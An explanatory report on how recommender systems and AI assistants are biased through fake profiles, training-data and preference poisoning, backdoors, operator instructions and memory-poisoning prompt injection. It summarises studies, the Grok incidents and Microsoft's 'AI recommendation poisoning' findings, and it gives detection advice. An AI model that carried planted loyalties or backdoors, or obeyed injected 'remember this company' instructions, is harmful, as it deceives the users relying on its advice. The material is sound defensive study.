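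The filler ratings can also help reveal the attack. Real people who agree about kitchen equipment usually differ about much else, but fake accounts built from the same recipe tend to be more alike, and they all rate the same target. An attacker can make the accounts more varied, but some will then be too unlike Ana to count as her neighbours. Detection software looks for clusters of similar accounts, and a later section covers how well it works.

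### Four recipes for a fake profile

Early researchers described several recipes for the filler. In each of these four, the fake account gives the target the highest possible rating.

| Attack | Filler | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random ratings for a random selection of items | Roughly how generous ratings on the site are |
| Average | Ratings close to each filler item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
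| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few very popular items, random ratings for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top ratings for items that a chosen group likes, low ratings for others | What that group likes |

The average attack requires knowing each product's average rating, which many shops print beside the product. The bandwagon attack requires only a bestseller list. It works because so many real users have rated the popular items that a fake account that rates them too will have something in common with those users. The segment attack suits a seller who wants to reach one kind of customer. The publisher of a new horror novel, for example, would have the fake accounts give high ratings to well-known horror novels.

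*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) tested random and average attacks on two kinds of collaborative filter, using film ratings. One kind compares users, as in Ana's case. The other, item-based kind finds items that the same people rate alike and recommends those similar to what the user already likes. The item-based kind was harder to manipulate. *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Mobasher and colleagues, 2007) then showed in simulations that item-based filters were also vulnerable to the right type of attack. The segment attack is effective against them because the same fake accounts give high ratings to both the group's favourites and the target, so the system treats these items as similar.

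Attackers can also push a competitor's item down. Mobasher and colleagues described a love/hate attack, in which fake accounts give the competitor's item the lowest rating and the filler items the highest. This attack requires almost no knowledge of the site.

For years, the main reason to doubt that these attacks mattered on a large site was the number of fake accounts they needed. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of all users to have a noticeable effect. On a platform with a million users, that is more than 10,000 accounts, and many sites limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register.

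### From recipes to a search problem

Later researchers stopped writing recipes and had software search for the most effective profiles. The problem it solves is:

choose F, with at most m profiles, to maximise exposure(target, train(D + F))

Here D is the real users' data, F is the set of fake profiles, and m is the largest number of fake profiles the attacker can add. "Train" means retraining the recommender on the combined data, and "exposure" is measured afterwards, on real users only. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) state the problem in almost this form, but express the limit as a share of all users.

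Fake profiles influence a recommender only once it retrains, so testing a single set of them means training a whole model. An outsider can't run the operator's training, so the attacker trains a substitute model on public data, such as the product reviews that Amazon has released for research, and adjusts the fakes until they work on the substitute. The fakes often work on the real system too, because different algorithms learn from the same pattern of which items people choose together.

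When attackers work this way, defenders can no longer look up the pattern that the filler follows. But the fake profiles still have to include the target and connect it to something that real users like.

Mao and colleagues built their attack around that connection. Suppose an attacker wants readers of crime novels to see an obscure gardening book. Promoting it to them directly is hard, because nothing in their histories suggests an interest in gardening. The attacker instead uses fake accounts to promote a "trigger item" that these readers would readily accept, perhaps a fairly popular thriller. The same accounts also choose the gardening book, so the system learns to associate the two and begins to offer the gardening book to people who like the thriller.

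A test of this attack used Amazon book data with 21,965 users and 20,679 books. The attacker had half of the data but did not know which algorithm the recommender used. With ten fake accounts, equal to 0.1% of the users in that half, the target book appeared in the top 20 for 1.14% of a group of readers with similar tastes, up from zero. With five accounts, it appeared for 0.38%. An earlier attack that promoted the target directly had no effect with either number of accounts.

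These effects are small in absolute terms. The percentages reported for that group are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that it contained about 1,050 people and the target reached around twelve of them. When the attackers instead aimed at a random third of all users, exposure was 0.40% with ten accounts and 0.01% with five, presumably because no single trigger item appeals to such a mixed group.

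Results from the smallest dataset, about 6,000 people rating films, are weaker still. With one of the three algorithms, three fake accounts raised exposure from 6.4% to 6.7%. However, the untampered version of the same system scored 6.4% in one set of runs and 7.0% in another, so the apparent gain is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The book results don't have this problem, because the untampered systems there never showed the target to anyone in the group. On this evidence, Mao and colleagues have shown that a handful of accounts can get a previously unseen item recommended, but not that they can take over a ranking.

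The attack was strongest when every fake account contained both the trigger item and the target, but this also made it easier to detect. Putting both in only 30% of the accounts made the fakes harder to spot but reduced the exposure the attacker gained by nearly half.

### When the recommender reads the listing

The filters described so far use no information about what an item is. A recommender built on a language model often receives the titles of a user's past purchases and an instruction to predict what the user will want next. The wording of a listing therefore affects its rank, and on many sites sellers write their own listings. An item that nobody has bought can still be recommended if its title resembles the titles of things the user likes. A seller can exploit this without opening fake accounts, in which case the evidence is in the listing's edit history instead of the account logs.

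*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that promotes a product by combining a rewritten title with fake accounts. The attacker could see 20% of the users' purchases and send the recommender a limited number of queries, but had no access to the model or its instructions. The attacker used the queries and visible purchases to guess at the instructions and train a smaller imitation of the recommender. Another language model then rewrote the product's title in the style of popular items, keeping the product's name and staying close to the original meaning. The fake accounts mixed the product with bestsellers in an order that looked like normal shopping.

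On Amazon beauty products, with 40,226 users, this attack raised the targets' exposure in the top ten from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a roughly fourfold gain. If these are shares of all users, the targets went from reaching about 4 people to about 16. The attack used about 800 fake accounts, equal to 2% of the user base. On a dataset of book readers, the targets appeared in nobody's top ten before or after the attack. This was a hard test because the five targets were among the least popular items in each catalogue, but an attacker would gain very little from these results.

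Changing only the title had inconsistent effects. Adding typing errors nearly doubled the beauty products' exposure, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it by a quarter. Both differences amount to a few people, so they may be due to chance. It's also questionable whether an honest rewrite counts as tampering, since sellers have always tried to make their products sound appealing and an accurate title misleads nobody. This attack is deceptive because of the fake purchases.

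Guan and colleagues report far larger effects on a recommender that uses product pictures as well as text. Such systems resist crude tampering fairly well because, if someone alters only the text, the picture still shows what the product is. The attack therefore changes both together, shifting them towards the typical look and wording of bestsellers in the same category. The attacker controls 0.1% of users and what they post, and knows which public models the recommender is built on but not how its owner has adapted them.

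On Amazon clothing data, about 39 such accounts out of 39,387 put the target in the top 20 for 72% of users, up from zero, and in the top five for 12%. Three older attacks that only added fake purchases put it in the top 20 for between 2% and 13% of users. Guan and colleagues also added the parts of their own attack one at a time. Fake purchases that placed the target beside popular items got it into the top 20 for 27% of users. Altering the pictures raised this to 42%, altering the text too raised it to 56%, and coordinating the two sets of changes raised it to 72%. Recommendations for other products stayed about as accurate as before, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

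The 72% may overstate what an attacker could achieve on a real site, for two reasons. First, before the attack, the system placed the product that the user actually chose next in its top 20 for 34% of users. That is very high for a catalogue of 23,033 items, so the test may have ranked only a short list of candidates, which would also make it much easier for the target to reach the top 20. Second, the attack as described adjusts the numerical features that the system extracts from a picture. A real seller can upload only a picture, and would have to find one that produces the same features.

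### A recommendation that appears only after a trigger

Some newer recommenders use a language model but give it no product descriptions when it makes a recommendation. They assign each item a short code based on its features, and the model writes the next item's code the way it would write the next word. According to *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), large short-video platforms already use such systems.

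One attack aims to promote a target item only to people who have just looked at a particular popular item. This makes the attack a backdoor, with the popular item as its trigger. A seller might want this because it reaches likely buyers and barely changes how often the target is shown overall, which an operator could be watching.

A preliminary experiment on Amazon's industrial and scientific products added fake histories, each a run of random items ending with the target, until these made up 1% of the training data. The target's exposure in the top ten rose by 0.1 percentage points. When the same number of fake histories also had the trigger item just before the target, exposure rose by 43.3 points among users whose history ended with the trigger. The difference arises because the model learns which items tend to follow others, and every altered history placed the target right after the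 trigger.

The full attack also chooses the items that come before the trigger. It queries the recommender to find short, common sequences that already make the trigger a likely next recommendation. With fake histories at 0.5% of the data, this added 36.7 points to the target's top-ten exposure on the industrial products, 21.5 on office products and 23.2 on short videos. In one test, the history ended with a digital caliper, a measuring tool. The poisoned model ranked a metal clamp first, while the clean model left it out of its top 50.

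These gains apply only to people who have just looked at the trigger, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.14% that Mao and colleagues achieved within a whole group of readers. The attacker also needs to query the recommender with invented histories and see the results. A hundred queries worked almost as well as an unlimited number on the video data, but an ordinary shop doesn't let visitors type in a purchase history. The attacker would have to create each history with real accounts, which takes longer and leaves more traces.

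The trigger matters more to an investigator than the exact percentages. Recommendations for users without the trigger stayed about as good as before, with a slight drop on the video data, so ordinary tests would probably miss the attack. But an investigator can feasibly check what the system recommends after each of the most popular items, because an attacker who wants many viewers has to choose a trigger that many people look at.

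### When the user is a piece of software

Fake accounts are unnecessary if a real account can be persuaded to supply the misleading clicks. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied this for AI agents that manage a person's social media account and can like posts on the person's behalf. In their simulated feed, a post's score depends on how closely it matches the user's profile and the posts that the account has recently liked:

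score = similarity to the profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted one has 0.68. The ordinary post ranks higher before the agent has liked anything. But if the agent has recently liked several posts that closely resemble the planted one, the planted post's average similarity to them might be 0.95, against 0.60 for the ordinary post. Each post's score is its similarity to the profile multiplied by one plus this average, so the planted post scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33 and moves ahead of the ordinary post, which scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

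The attacker leads the agent away from the user's interests in small steps. The attacker plants all the posts at once, but they are designed in five stages. The first stage matches the profile closely, and each later stage matches it less well while staying similar to the one before. Each round of likes makes the next stage more likely to appear. The attacker needs to know the user's public biography, but not which language model the agent runs on.

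Xing and colleagues ran this with 50 user profiles, 2,000 real posts and 200 planted ones, over 400 rounds in which the agent saw ten posts at a time. Posts from the last stage first filled half of the feed after roughly 180 to 250 rounds on average, depending on which of six language models acted as the user. Two of the models liked the planted posts about as often as the real ones, and the feed still shifted. This suggests that the scoring rule caused much of the shift and the posts did not have to be especially persuasive.

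The simulation favours the attacker in some respects. Planted posts made up 9% of all available posts, compared with 0.1% of users in the IndirectAD and VENOMREC tests. No new posts arrived during the 400 rounds, and the system stopped showing posts the agent had already liked, so the supply of relevant ordinary posts shrank. In a real feed, planted posts would have to compete with new ones arriving every minute. The simulation also left out popularity and post age, which real feeds commonly take into account.

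### What is known about live platforms

All five studies used public datasets or simulations, and none measured an effect on a commercial service. Mao and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about large industrial platforms. A real attacker would have to pay for accounts, behave consistently over time and get past software that looks for bots and suspicious groups of accounts. The experiments mostly skip these steps and start with the fake data already in the training set.

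Researchers have attacked live sites. Mao and colleagues mention one team that sent fake clicks to YouTube, Google and Amazon by exploiting a weakness in how browsers handle requests, and another that attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. The second study dates from 2017, and these companies have had years to change their systems. Such tests are good evidence that outsiders could influence commercial recommenders at the time, but weak evidence about how easy it is now. Large platforms do have fake accounts, as Facebook and Twitter have found, but only the platforms have the data to measure how much those accounts change the recommendations other people receive.

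It is also unclear how the results would scale, and datasets of 6,000 to 100,000 users are too small to settle the question. Researchers usually express the size of an attack as a share of all users, and 0.05% is 5 accounts in the book experiment but 100,000 on a platform with 200 million users. Scaling by share may overstate the difficulty, because in Ana's case the maker needed two accounts that were closer to her than her real neighbours, regardless of the total number of customers. But a larger platform has more people who closely resemble Ana, so the fakes would have to match her tastes more exactly to displace them.

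However, those datasets are about the size of a specialist online shop's customer base. A shop with 20,000 customers might retrain its recommender every week on its accounts' clicks, and it probably has no fraud team. An attacker could create ten fake accounts there for almost nothing. The published experiments probably describe the risk to such a shop better than the risk to Amazon, even though much of the data came from Amazon.

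## How training data and tuning bias a language model

Someone who wants a chat assistant to favour one brand has to change the model's pre-training text, the example answers used for fine-tuning, the human judgements of which answers are better, or the operator's standing instructions. Fake users can't bias a language model the way they bias a shop's ranking, because it has no table of ratings.

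### Pre-training text

A language model picks up the slant of the text it trains on, so a mattress maker could bias the model in its favor by planting web pages that claim its mattress cures back pain. The company could also create a favorable slant honestly, by making a good mattress that people praise.

Outsiders can edit much of the text that developers collect for pre-training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text. They also tested how much text an attacker needs to plant. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, which had 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000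 documents of the length they planted.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Larger models generally trained on more text, as they do in practice. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each document was an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

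The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is how hard a piece of text is to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and the rise exceeded 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. In another experiment, on a half-trained open model, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

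This doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model recommend a particular mattress. Gibberish is easy to teach because the response is the same whatever the question. The trigger phrase was also probably rare or absent in the rest of the training text, so the poisoned documents had little to compete with. Planted praise for a mattress would compete with thousands of real reviews. A useful commercial bias also has to produce fluent answers to questions customers ask in their own words, without a secret phrase. The German experiment comes a little closer, since its output still makes sense, but it too has one fixed trigger and one fixed change. Souly and colleagues say future work should test whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

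They also tested these models straight after pre-training, before the tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive that tuning. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Earlier work they cite suggests that gibberish backdoors can survive later tuning, but only in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

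Still, developers can't count on the size of their training data to dilute an attack. If an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents regardless of the dataset's size, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant them and screeners more text to search.

### Fine-tuning examples

If the example answers on one subject all lean the same way, the model learns to answer new questions on that subject with the same slant. Those who could add slanted answers include publishers of free datasets, contractors who write examples, the developer's staff, and companies that tune a finished model for their own products.

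*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls this stage "arguably more accessible" to attackers than pre-training, but that depends on the developer. A small firm that downloads its examples from a public site is fairly exposed, while a large company's private files would be much harder for an outsider to reach.

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a few training examples can bias a model on one subject without changing the rest of its behaviour. They replaced 52 of the 52,000 examples (0.1%) used to fine-tune Alpaca, an open assistant with 7 billion parameters, with ordinary questions about Joe Biden and subtly negative answers. The model then answered 40% of new questions about Biden negatively, up from none. With only 26 such examples, it answered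 26% negatively.

The researchers call the attack virtual prompt injection because the model behaves as though someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question. The subject itself is the trigger, so ordinary users set it off without knowing it exists. The table gives results for three subjects with 520 poisoned examples. The researchers trained a separate model for each subject and each direction.

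| Subject | Negative answers, original model | Negative answers, model trained to criticise | Positive answers, original model | Positive answers, model trained to praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

The model was easiest to turn against OpenAI and hardest to turn against abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had seen much more text about abortion than about OpenAI in pre-training, and that a bias is easier to plant when the model has seen less about the subject. If they are right, planted text could shift a model's answers about a new product more than its answers about a famous one. The results for praise can't confirm this, because the original model was already positive about Biden and OpenAI in more than 80% of its answers and couldn't become much more so. For the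 same reason, planted praise is harder to detect without a baseline.

The poisoned model did as well as the original on general questions, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the change. But when another language model rated the quality of answers about Biden, the score fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The researchers found the bias hard to recognise in individual answers without looking up the facts. Screening the training examples for quality removed most of the poisoned ones in most cases, but telling the finished model to avoid bias did almost nothing to correct its slanted opinions.

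In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could plant a product recommendation in a language model. They trained several models to name McDonald's when a question contained the words "fast food", mixing 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones, and then asked 50 new questions containing those words. With 100 poisoned examples, a Llama model named McDonald's in 89% of its answers, a Mistral model in 93% and a Qwen model in 82%. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

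These rates overstate the bias, because an untampered model would also name McDonald's in many answers about fast food, but the results tables don't include a rate for such a model. The test also accepted any sensible mention, so an answer that listed McDonald's among six chains could count as a success. But with only 10 poisoned examples, the rates for the same three models were 61%, 46% and 31%. Using 100 raised them by 28 to 52 percentage points, and the chain's ordinary popularity can't explain that increase.

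Li and colleagues largely avoided the baseline problem in another experiment, in which they trained the same models to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company when asked about AI companies. An untampered model should almost never mention McDonald's in these answers. With 100 poisoned examples, the Llama model named it in 95% of answers, the Mistral model in all of them and the Qwen model in 44%. The method can therefore insert a chosen name into answers where it doesn't belong.

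Training on clean examples afterwards only partly removed the effect. In the Llama model with 200 poisoned examples, it reduced the fast-food rate from 96% to 73%. Without a baseline, it's unclear how much of the 73% is leftover bias rather than ordinary popularity. For the false claim about AI, where the baseline should be near zero, the rate fell from 98% to 69%, so much of the backdoor survived. Adding more clean examples from the start may not help. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

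The attack also worked on GPT-4o. Only OpenAI holds that model's weights, but it let customers fine-tune its models on examples they uploaded. A company that sells an assistant built on a well-known model may therefore have added a preference of its own, even if the original developer is reputable.

### Preference data

Developers often use people's judgements of which of two answers is better to train a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements. They then train the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If someone can influence the judgements so that answers mentioning a brand are marked as better, the reward model gives such answers higher scores, and training on those scores makes the assistant more likely to mention the brand.

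In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added biased answer pairs to two public datasets. In each added pair, the answer marked as better praised a target or, in other runs, criticised it. The six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and Shell. The researchers added 2,000 pairs to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000, or roughly 5% and 1%. An 11-billion-parameter assistant then wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model picked the best, and the assistant trained on the winners. The researchers repeated this for three rounds.

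In 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and direction, the unwanted mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the final answers. Praise spread fastest, and in ten of the twelve cases with a positive slant, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even to unrelated questions. These are successes only in a narrow sense, because users would soon notice an assistant that brings up Coca Cola when asked about tax returns. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that more carefully targeted pairs might limit the mentions to relevant questions, but they did not test this. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers.

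This stage strengthened the bias, unlike the clean training described so far. In most of the experiments, one round doubled the frequency of the planted mentions. The standard check on a reward model measures how often it agrees with people on clean pairs. That score was about 72% both before and after poisoning.

The attack was much weaker when it reached only the example answers. The researchers used an untampered reward model to choose among answers from an assistant that had gone through the poisoned training. The selected answers rarely mentioned the target, except where most of the available answers already did. This suggests taking the example answers and the preference judgements from different sources, so that one dishonest supplier can't supply both.

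The attacker needs thousands of pairs here, far more than the 52 examples in the Biden experiment, although the two studies used different models and measured different things. A contractor who grades answers could supply that many, as could someone who publishes a dataset for developers to download. Fake voters might also be able to bias a model through the larger of the two datasets, because its preferences come from votes on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can open an account. The researchers did not test this.

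### Operator instructions and the Grok incidents

Instead of changing the training, an operator can write the preference into the model's standing instructions. How well this works depends on how well the model follows instructions. When Yan and colleagues instructed Alpaca to be subtly more negative about Biden, it gave negative answers to 11% of the questions, far fewer than after poisoned training. The instruction alone raised the rate for a more capable OpenAI model of the time from 0.5% to 44%. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so a one-sentence instruction is probably enough now.

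When a bias comes from an instruction that the software adds to every conversation, no training can remove it, but an administrator can delete the instruction in seconds. The instruction is also written in plain language, so an employee can leak it and users can sometimes trick the assistant into repeating it. Yan and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might prefer to train the bias into the model for this reason.

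Two incidents in 2025 involved xAI's chatbot Grok, which is built into Elon Musk's social network, X. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened.

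xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions on X at about 3:15 that morning, Gizmodo reported. The altered instructions required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for such changes "was circumvented". xAI reversed the change and promised checks to prevent employees from altering the instructions without review. It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to the AI news site The Decoder (2025).

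On this account the change was deliberate, since nobody writes an instruction on a particular political subject by accident. The motive is unknown. xAI didn't publicly name whoever made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The claim that the change was unauthorised also rests on the company's word. Outsiders could see the effect for themselves, and they noticed it quickly because the instruction also affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, many users might have taken the replies for Grok's normal view.

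After the May incident, xAI published Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This lets outsiders look for a planted sentence, as long as the published version is the one in use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to handle loyalties that a company documents openly, but hidden ones need technical solutions as well.

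In July, users found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported that the official instructions didn't tell the model to do this, so they don't explain the behavior.

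xAI said that the cause was a chain of reasoning. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the company explained that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Since it had information that xAI had made it, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI responded by changing the instructions. The new version, as The Decoder (2025) quoted it, required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also said that looking to its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which implies that at least part of the cause lay in the training.

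The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company that would be responsible if someone had planned the behaviour, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training data. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he sees as the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. This shows that he wanted to influence Grok's politics, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted it to look up his posts. xAI's training records and what its staff wrote about the model at the time could settle whether the behaviour was planned, as internal emails did for Practice Fusion.

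Users noticed the July behaviour partly because the search appeared on the screen. If the model had learned Musk's opinions in training, it could have produced the same answers without searching.

### What sets the attacker's cost

Computing power is a minor expense. A complete run of the McDonald's attack, including fine-tuning, took Li and colleagues about 21 minutes and cost about 30 cents. Getting poisoned material into someone else's training data is harder, and the amount needed depends on what the model is supposed to do.

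A model can learn to give a fixed answer to a fixed trigger from few examples, because every poisoned example teaches the same association. To learn a preference that depends on context, it needs examples of when to act on the preference and when not to. Suppose a contractor wants a bank's assistant to recommend one fund, but only to customers who are new to investing, have large savings and haven't asked about fees. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight kinds of customer, and the contractor wants the assistant to push the fund to only one. If trained on examples of that kind alone, the model might recommend the fund to everybody, much as the poisoned assistants praised Coca Cola when asked unrelated questions. So the contractor also needs examples of ordinary advice for the other seven kinds, worded in enough different ways that the model learns the conditions rather than a few stock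 phrases.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) poisoned preference data so that a model would help with violent requests, but only when the user sounded angry. The researchers observe that backdoors with fixed triggers need a close match in the user's words to work reliably. To cover anger in general, they generated more than 5,000 angry messages that varied in topic, dialect and tone, and selected representative ones for the poisoned data. Angry messages that the model had not seen in training activated this backdoor more reliably than they activated backdoors built on fixed triggers.

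Some fixed answers are harder to train into a model. Yan and colleagues also trained Alpaca to insert the same line of code into every Python program it wrote. This took about 260 examples to have any effect, ten times as many as it took to shift the model's opinions about Biden. They suggest the line was hard to learn because it had nothing to do with the request and could go anywhere in the program. Li and colleagues had similar trouble training a model to recommend "strong accept" for any scientific paper that contained a hidden trigger. The trigger worked 8% of the time when poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data, and 56% of the time when they made up half. Further fine-tuning on clean reviews removed the effect completely. They think the trigger is hard to pick out in such long documents. A fixed answer takes few examples to install when it fits the question and the trigger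 stands out, as when the words "fast food" trigger a recommendation for a particular restaurant chain.

Researchers don't yet know how much harder it becomes to bias a model as the condition that triggers the bias gets more complex. Yan and colleagues expected the difficulty to rise but did not test this systematically. Forethought lists as a question for future research whether innocent-looking data can train a model to behave in sophisticated harmful ways after a password. Lamerton and Roger's models favoured a politician only when the user already held extreme views, which shows that someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process can create a conditional preference, but an outsider who can only slip in a few documents has a much harder task.

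An operator can add conditions with almost no effort. The bank itself could describe the right customers to its assistant in one sentence, and a capable model would probably follow that instruction without any training. The sentence would also name the fund and state every condition, so an auditor who obtained the instructions could find the bias by reading them.

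## How content an assistant reads or remembers biases its advice

An outsider can't edit an assistant's standing instructions but can plant text in the web pages, documents, product listings and saved memories it reads. Some planted text is a command. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an assistant wrongly follows text in a link, page or document as an instruction. Planted text can also bias advice without a command, by praising a product in words the model responds to or by being the only text on a subject. None of this changes the model's weights, so someone who examines only the model will find nothing wrong.

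### From a click to a recommendation

In February 2026 Microsoft described how one click could lead to a bad purchase, using an invented cloud computing supplier called Relecloud. A chief financial officer reads a blog post and clicks a button marked "Summarize with AI". The button links to an assistant's website, and the link's address contains a prewritten request. Most major assistants accept such links, which can also be used just to save typing. The request here is for a summary of the post, followed by a statement that Relecloud is the best provider to recommend for business investments. The assistant writes the summary and also saves the statement in its memory.

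Weeks later the officer asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers. The software gives the model the question along with the saved remark, which the model treats as something the officer wanted it to know. The model strongly recommends Relecloud, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract. The officer has forgotten the click, and nothing in the new conversation points back to it. Putting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory is called memory poisoning. Microsoft calls memory poisoning used for promotion "AI recommendation poisoning".

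The plan can fail if the assistant blocks the request or declines to save the remark, if the software doesn't bring it up weeks later, or if the model gives more weight to evidence that another supplier is better. But a memory that gets through can have a large effect. In *MEMORY Wins All*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of GPT-5.5's answers in two kinds of task matched an opinion planted in an agent's memory. Their own filter caught 82.1% of planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of ordinary ones.

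### What Microsoft counted

Relecloud is fictitious, but real companies use such links. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts meant to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. The typical prompt was an instruction to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive ones contained a whole sales pitch for the assistant to remember, with a list of product features.

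The researchers traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, which is ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website, and plugins that do the same job. The tools are marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the common practice of adjusting a page so that it ranks higher in search results. Many of the 31 companies may therefore have thought of the buttons as ordinary marketing.

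Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The count also doesn't measure how common the practice is. Microsoft looked at links in emails, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites, and it didn't say how many harmless summary links were in the same traffic. Most "Summarize with AI" buttons only summarize, according to CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026). The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) overstates the finding by referring to more than 50 companies, apparently because the OECD mistook the number of prompts for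 the number of companies.

### Signs of a planted memory

Microsoft advises security teams to search for links that lead to an AI assistant and contain a pre-written request with words such as "remember", "trusted source", "authoritative source", "in future conversations" or "cite". Its sample searches cover emails, messages in its workplace chat program Teams, and records of links employees clicked. Security teams can also search browser histories and web traffic logs for the same words.

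A link in an inbox proves only that somebody sent it. A click record shows that an employee opened it, but only an entry in the assistant's memory shows that the assistant saved the note in the link. The link may be hard to find by the time the advice looks suspicious, because Microsoft's search tool covers up to 30 days of raw records and a memory can last much longer. A keyword search also misses requests that are worded differently or written in other languages, and it flags harmless links, such as one that prompts an assistant to cite its sources.

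Most assistants have a settings page where users can check their saved memories in a few minutes. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, it is under "Personalization". Microsoft recommends that users delete any entry they don't remember creating, and clear the whole memory now and then if they have clicked questionable links. Entries that name a company and contain instructions for how to treat it are the most suspicious, since ordinary memories tend to be about the user's own work, habits and preferences. Before clicking a summary button, users can hold the pointer over it to see the address, where the extra request may be readable.

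Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal the planted note, but models sometimes give made-up reasons, so a good explanation doesn't show that the recommendation is unbiased. Users can learn more by deleting the note and asking the question again several times, or by asking it from a clean account.

### Product text and position

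An assistant can also be misled by text it has just read in a product listing, which checking its memory won't prevent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure how listings influence AI agents that shop for people. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each version they shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave random products labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the labels were random, differences in product quality can't explain their effect.

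They analysed the choices with a standard model in which each feature raises or lowers a product's score:

chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) for all eight products)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, its odds become 2.9 to 9, so its chance of being chosen rises to 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 9), or 24%.

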